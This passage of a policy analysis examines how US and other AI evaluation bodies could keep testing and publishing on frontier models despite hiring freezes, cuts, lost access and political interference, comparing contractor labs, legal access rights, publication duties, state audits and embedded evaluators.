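The example assumes that nobody on a term leaves early or gets an extension. The length of its hiring freeze is realistic, since Trump's 2025 freeze on most federal civilian hiring lasted from 20 January to 15 October. A team on four-year terms does slightly better than the mixed team, but only the mixed team keeps some people who remember how it tested models five years earlier.

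Permanent posts protect a team against a freeze much better than against deliberate cuts. An order eliminated most of the civilian posts at the Pentagon's testing office, regardless of what contracts their holders had. Permanent jobs are also hard to fill at government pay. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* estimates that new PhDs at AI companies often earn twice the pay cap for most government workers, and senior researchers at least five times.

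The AI Security and Innovation Act would let the commerce secretary hire up to 15 technical experts outside the usual rules and pay them up to the vice president's salary. That might secure the senior staff. At IFP's estimate of $350,000 a year for each technical employee, the 60 testers in the example would cost $21 million. That is slightly more than the bill would authorise, and the institute would still have to pay for computing.

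### A laboratory run by a contractor

The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, proposes avoiding the pay problem by creating a National AI Laboratory for the Commerce Department. It would be a federally funded research and development centre, which an outside organisation runs for an agency under a long-term contract, as Caltech runs the Jet Propulsion Laboratory for NASA. The agency sets the aims, and the laboratory chooses its methods and sets its own pay. Researchers could also publish, which the Federation thinks would attract people tired of company secrecy.

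The Federation estimated that a prototype with dozens of researchers and support staff might cost a few tens of millions of dollars a year. For the full version, it pointed to the Software Engineering Institute, a defence research centre with about 700 staff and a yearly budget of about $130 million. Either would take time to open. For a similar cybersecurity centre, NIST took 17 months to get from the first public notice in April 2013 to the contract in September 2014. AI developers may release several generations of models in that time.

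The proposal acknowledges problems elsewhere, including micromanagement of the Energy Department's laboratories, opaque contract renewals, and centres that drift beyond their mission. It gives less attention to the main danger here, which is that the government can end a contract faster than it can disband a civil service team. Hegseth gave the Pentagon testing office's contractors seven days' notice. They included the Institute for Defense Analyses, which runs research centres of this kind and kept the office's test data.

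Liu's October 2026 plan would avoid the long start-up by using existing centres. The Defense Department would choose some of them to check the assessments that the NSA now makes alone, and agencies with security clearance would keep the final decision. Her candidates include one of the Institute for Defense Analyses' own centres. These centres take no money from the developers they would assess, which is an advantage over private auditors. But they depend on the Defense Department, so they could check the NSA's assessments more confidently than they could resist the defence secretary.

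### A right to see the models

Testers who work by invitation can lose access for reasons unrelated to their work, as the UK institute did in September 2026. That month, many campaign groups signed a letter telling senators that companies' voluntary commitments to transparency "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to" (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026). The groups asked Congress to make independent audits compulsory.

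A legal right of access would shift that balance, but only if the law covers the model and testers have time to use their access. The EU's AI Act applies to models that developers place on the European market, so it might not have covered Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic offered only to American organisations. Some lawyers argue that the act's research exemption applies to tests of unreleased models, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (2026).

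A less obvious risk is that evaluators run out of time. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) considers a framework under which CAISI, the US institute, would have to test every leading model before release but could not block one. If CAISI missed its deadline, developers could go ahead. The analysis concludes that such a rule binds "in proportion to CAISI's capacity", so an administration could defeat it without repealing anything by leaving the institute short of staff.

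### Duties to publish

In June 2026, officials outside the US institute could tell it to stop publishing because no law required it to publish. The AI Security and Innovation Act would change this only a little, by providing that the director "may" publish any evaluation, "as the Director determines appropriate". That would give a director legal grounds to resist an instruction from another office, but the commerce secretary could presumably still replace the director.

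The bill's confidentiality clause could make matters worse. Information that a developer gives the institute would stay secret unless the developer agreed to release it, and no government could use it to regulate the company. It's unclear whether this covers the institute's own test scores on a model the developer supplied, but a company with a poor score would surely argue that it does. The clause wouldn't cover Chinese models whose weights anyone can download, so the institute could lawfully go on publishing only its findings on Chinese systems.

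A stronger law would require the institute to publish by a fixed date and to give congressional committees the reasons for anything it left out. The wording would matter, because the Pentagon testing office's reports did not stay on a public website even though the office had to report to Congress.

Publishing results can still help attackers. Leaving out the details of a weakness, as the UK institute does, removes most of that danger, but attackers can use even a score alone to choose which model to try. This matters less for open-weight models, which attackers can test themselves. For closed models, a rule fixing the publication date could allow a delay while the developer repairs a serious fault.

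### Tests that outlast the team

Stored tests let a new team, or a hostile one, repeat an old measurement. This helps when staff leave, or when a leader dismisses an awkward finding as one official's opinion. The UK institute has released its testing software, Inspect, so people could still use it if the institute closed. 18F's guides survived because former employees happened to have saved copies. The Pentagon's testers spent two months without their data, which suggests a simple rule that at least two organisations should hold a copy of every test and its results.

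The software can be public, but the questions usually have to stay secret, as NIST's face recognition photographs do. Stored tests also become too easy as models improve. On the simulated network attack that the two institutes gave Kimi K3, the strongest American models already came close to finishing on average. A new leader could keep running that test for years and learn almost nothing about later models. A testing body therefore needs money for new tests as well as an archive of old ones.

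This is also an argument for using private testers. Supporters of the Great American AI Act say that the government cannot simply pay the institute to run the tests "[b]ecause the tests don't exist yet", as the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* put it, and that researchers will have to rebuild them repeatedly. The sponsors similarly claim in the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (2026) that private organisations are "inherently more agile than a federal regulator". The Institute for Security and Technology, however, thinks that while there are only roughly five leading developers, government testers could be faster and more independent than an audit industry that does not yet exist.

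### A second evaluator outside the executive

Most of the protections so far depend on the executive branch respecting them. An evaluator that doesn't answer to the executive branch can keep testing and publishing when a president tells the main one to stop. The UK institute filled this role for American models in 2026 until the White House interrupted its access too, so a foreign backup is useful but can also lose access.

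American states can also keep evaluation going, since a new president does not bring a new governor. In July 2026 Illinois became the first state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The audits begin in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). California's law already requires developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. In *Trust but Verify* (2026), Ziosi expects the way California applies this law to affect policy elsewhere in the United States and abroad.

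Congress could weaken the state audits before they start. The Great American AI Act would override state laws that specifically target the development of AI models, and its own audit rules would expire after three years, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The override would expire at the same time, so states could then act again, but they would first have to rebuild whatever they had stopped. The SAFE AI Act would leave stronger state laws in place. Rep. Sara Jacobs called it "a floor – not a ceiling" in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). A floor is the better choice for durability, because one vote in Washington could not then end every audit.

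Auditors whom developers choose and pay have a reason to be lenient. The Great American AI Act would let the institute revoke the licence of an auditor that was not independent, but this safeguard would depend on the same institute that the auditors are supposed to back up. Hashim and colleagues reported that the White House's Super Intelligence Force has separately given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors. That could produce a second set of evaluators quickly, but the next administration could easily drop the demand.

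Some evaluators already work inside AI companies. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, access similar to that of Anthropic employees. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions, according to its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other groups. The groups publish independently, but OpenAI may remove confidential material and ask for delays, according to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

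METR has shown that it will criticise a company that gives it access. It agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in the company's models was low, but its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". This kind of access depends on the company's agreement rather than the White House, so it would survive a change of president but might not survive a change of chief executive.

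Placing government examiners inside companies would replace that agreement with a legal right. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) bases this idea on the officials who work inside defence factories, large banks and nuclear plants. The SAFE AI Act would do something similar. Resident examiners see problems early, but they may come to share the outlook of the people they work with, which is why the Nuclear Regulatory Commission limits how long an inspector may stay at one plant. They would also belong to the executive, so they could not replace an outside evaluator.

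Congress could employ the second evaluator itself, perhaps by reviving its Office of Technology Assessment. If the office only tested models and reported to Congress, the president could not dismiss its staff. It would still need to get access to models, and a new majority could cut off its funds again.

### Rigid laws and the price of independence

A statute written for today's models may be out of date by the time an agency carries it out. The 500-user threshold in the Pentagon's 2025 assessment duty is already an example. Legislators can avoid much of this problem by setting the duty in law and leaving the details to officials. The AI Security and Innovation Act would have the institute publish and update its own definition of a "covered frontier system". The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, and the Commission can change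 that number without a new act. But an administration that disliked testing could use this flexibility to define the covered systems so narrowly that few models qualified.

An expiry date is a cruder way to keep a law current than a compulsory review. If the AI Security and Innovation Act became law in the spring of 2027, it would lapse in the spring of 2032, during a presidential election campaign. Opponents of the institute could then remove its legal basis just by delaying a renewal vote. A compulsory review after five years would give Congress the same chance to update the law without making closure the default.

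The evidence for independence is weaker. A statute guarantees the independence of the Pentagon's testing office, but the office lost influence with the armed services after Hegseth removed its senior deputies. The UK institute has almost no formal independence, yet its directors' letter reached Burnham and the public within about a day. The EU's experience will eventually show whether companies become more guarded when testing can lead to a fine, but its powers are only four months old.

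These cases do not show that independence itself drives leaders away. The UK institute's influence came from Burnham's interest and a short route to his office. A law could guarantee that route without letting the prime minister edit the findings, but it could not make him interested. The Pentagon's testing directors have long had a legal right to take their findings straight to the defence secretary, but Hegseth still cut their office.
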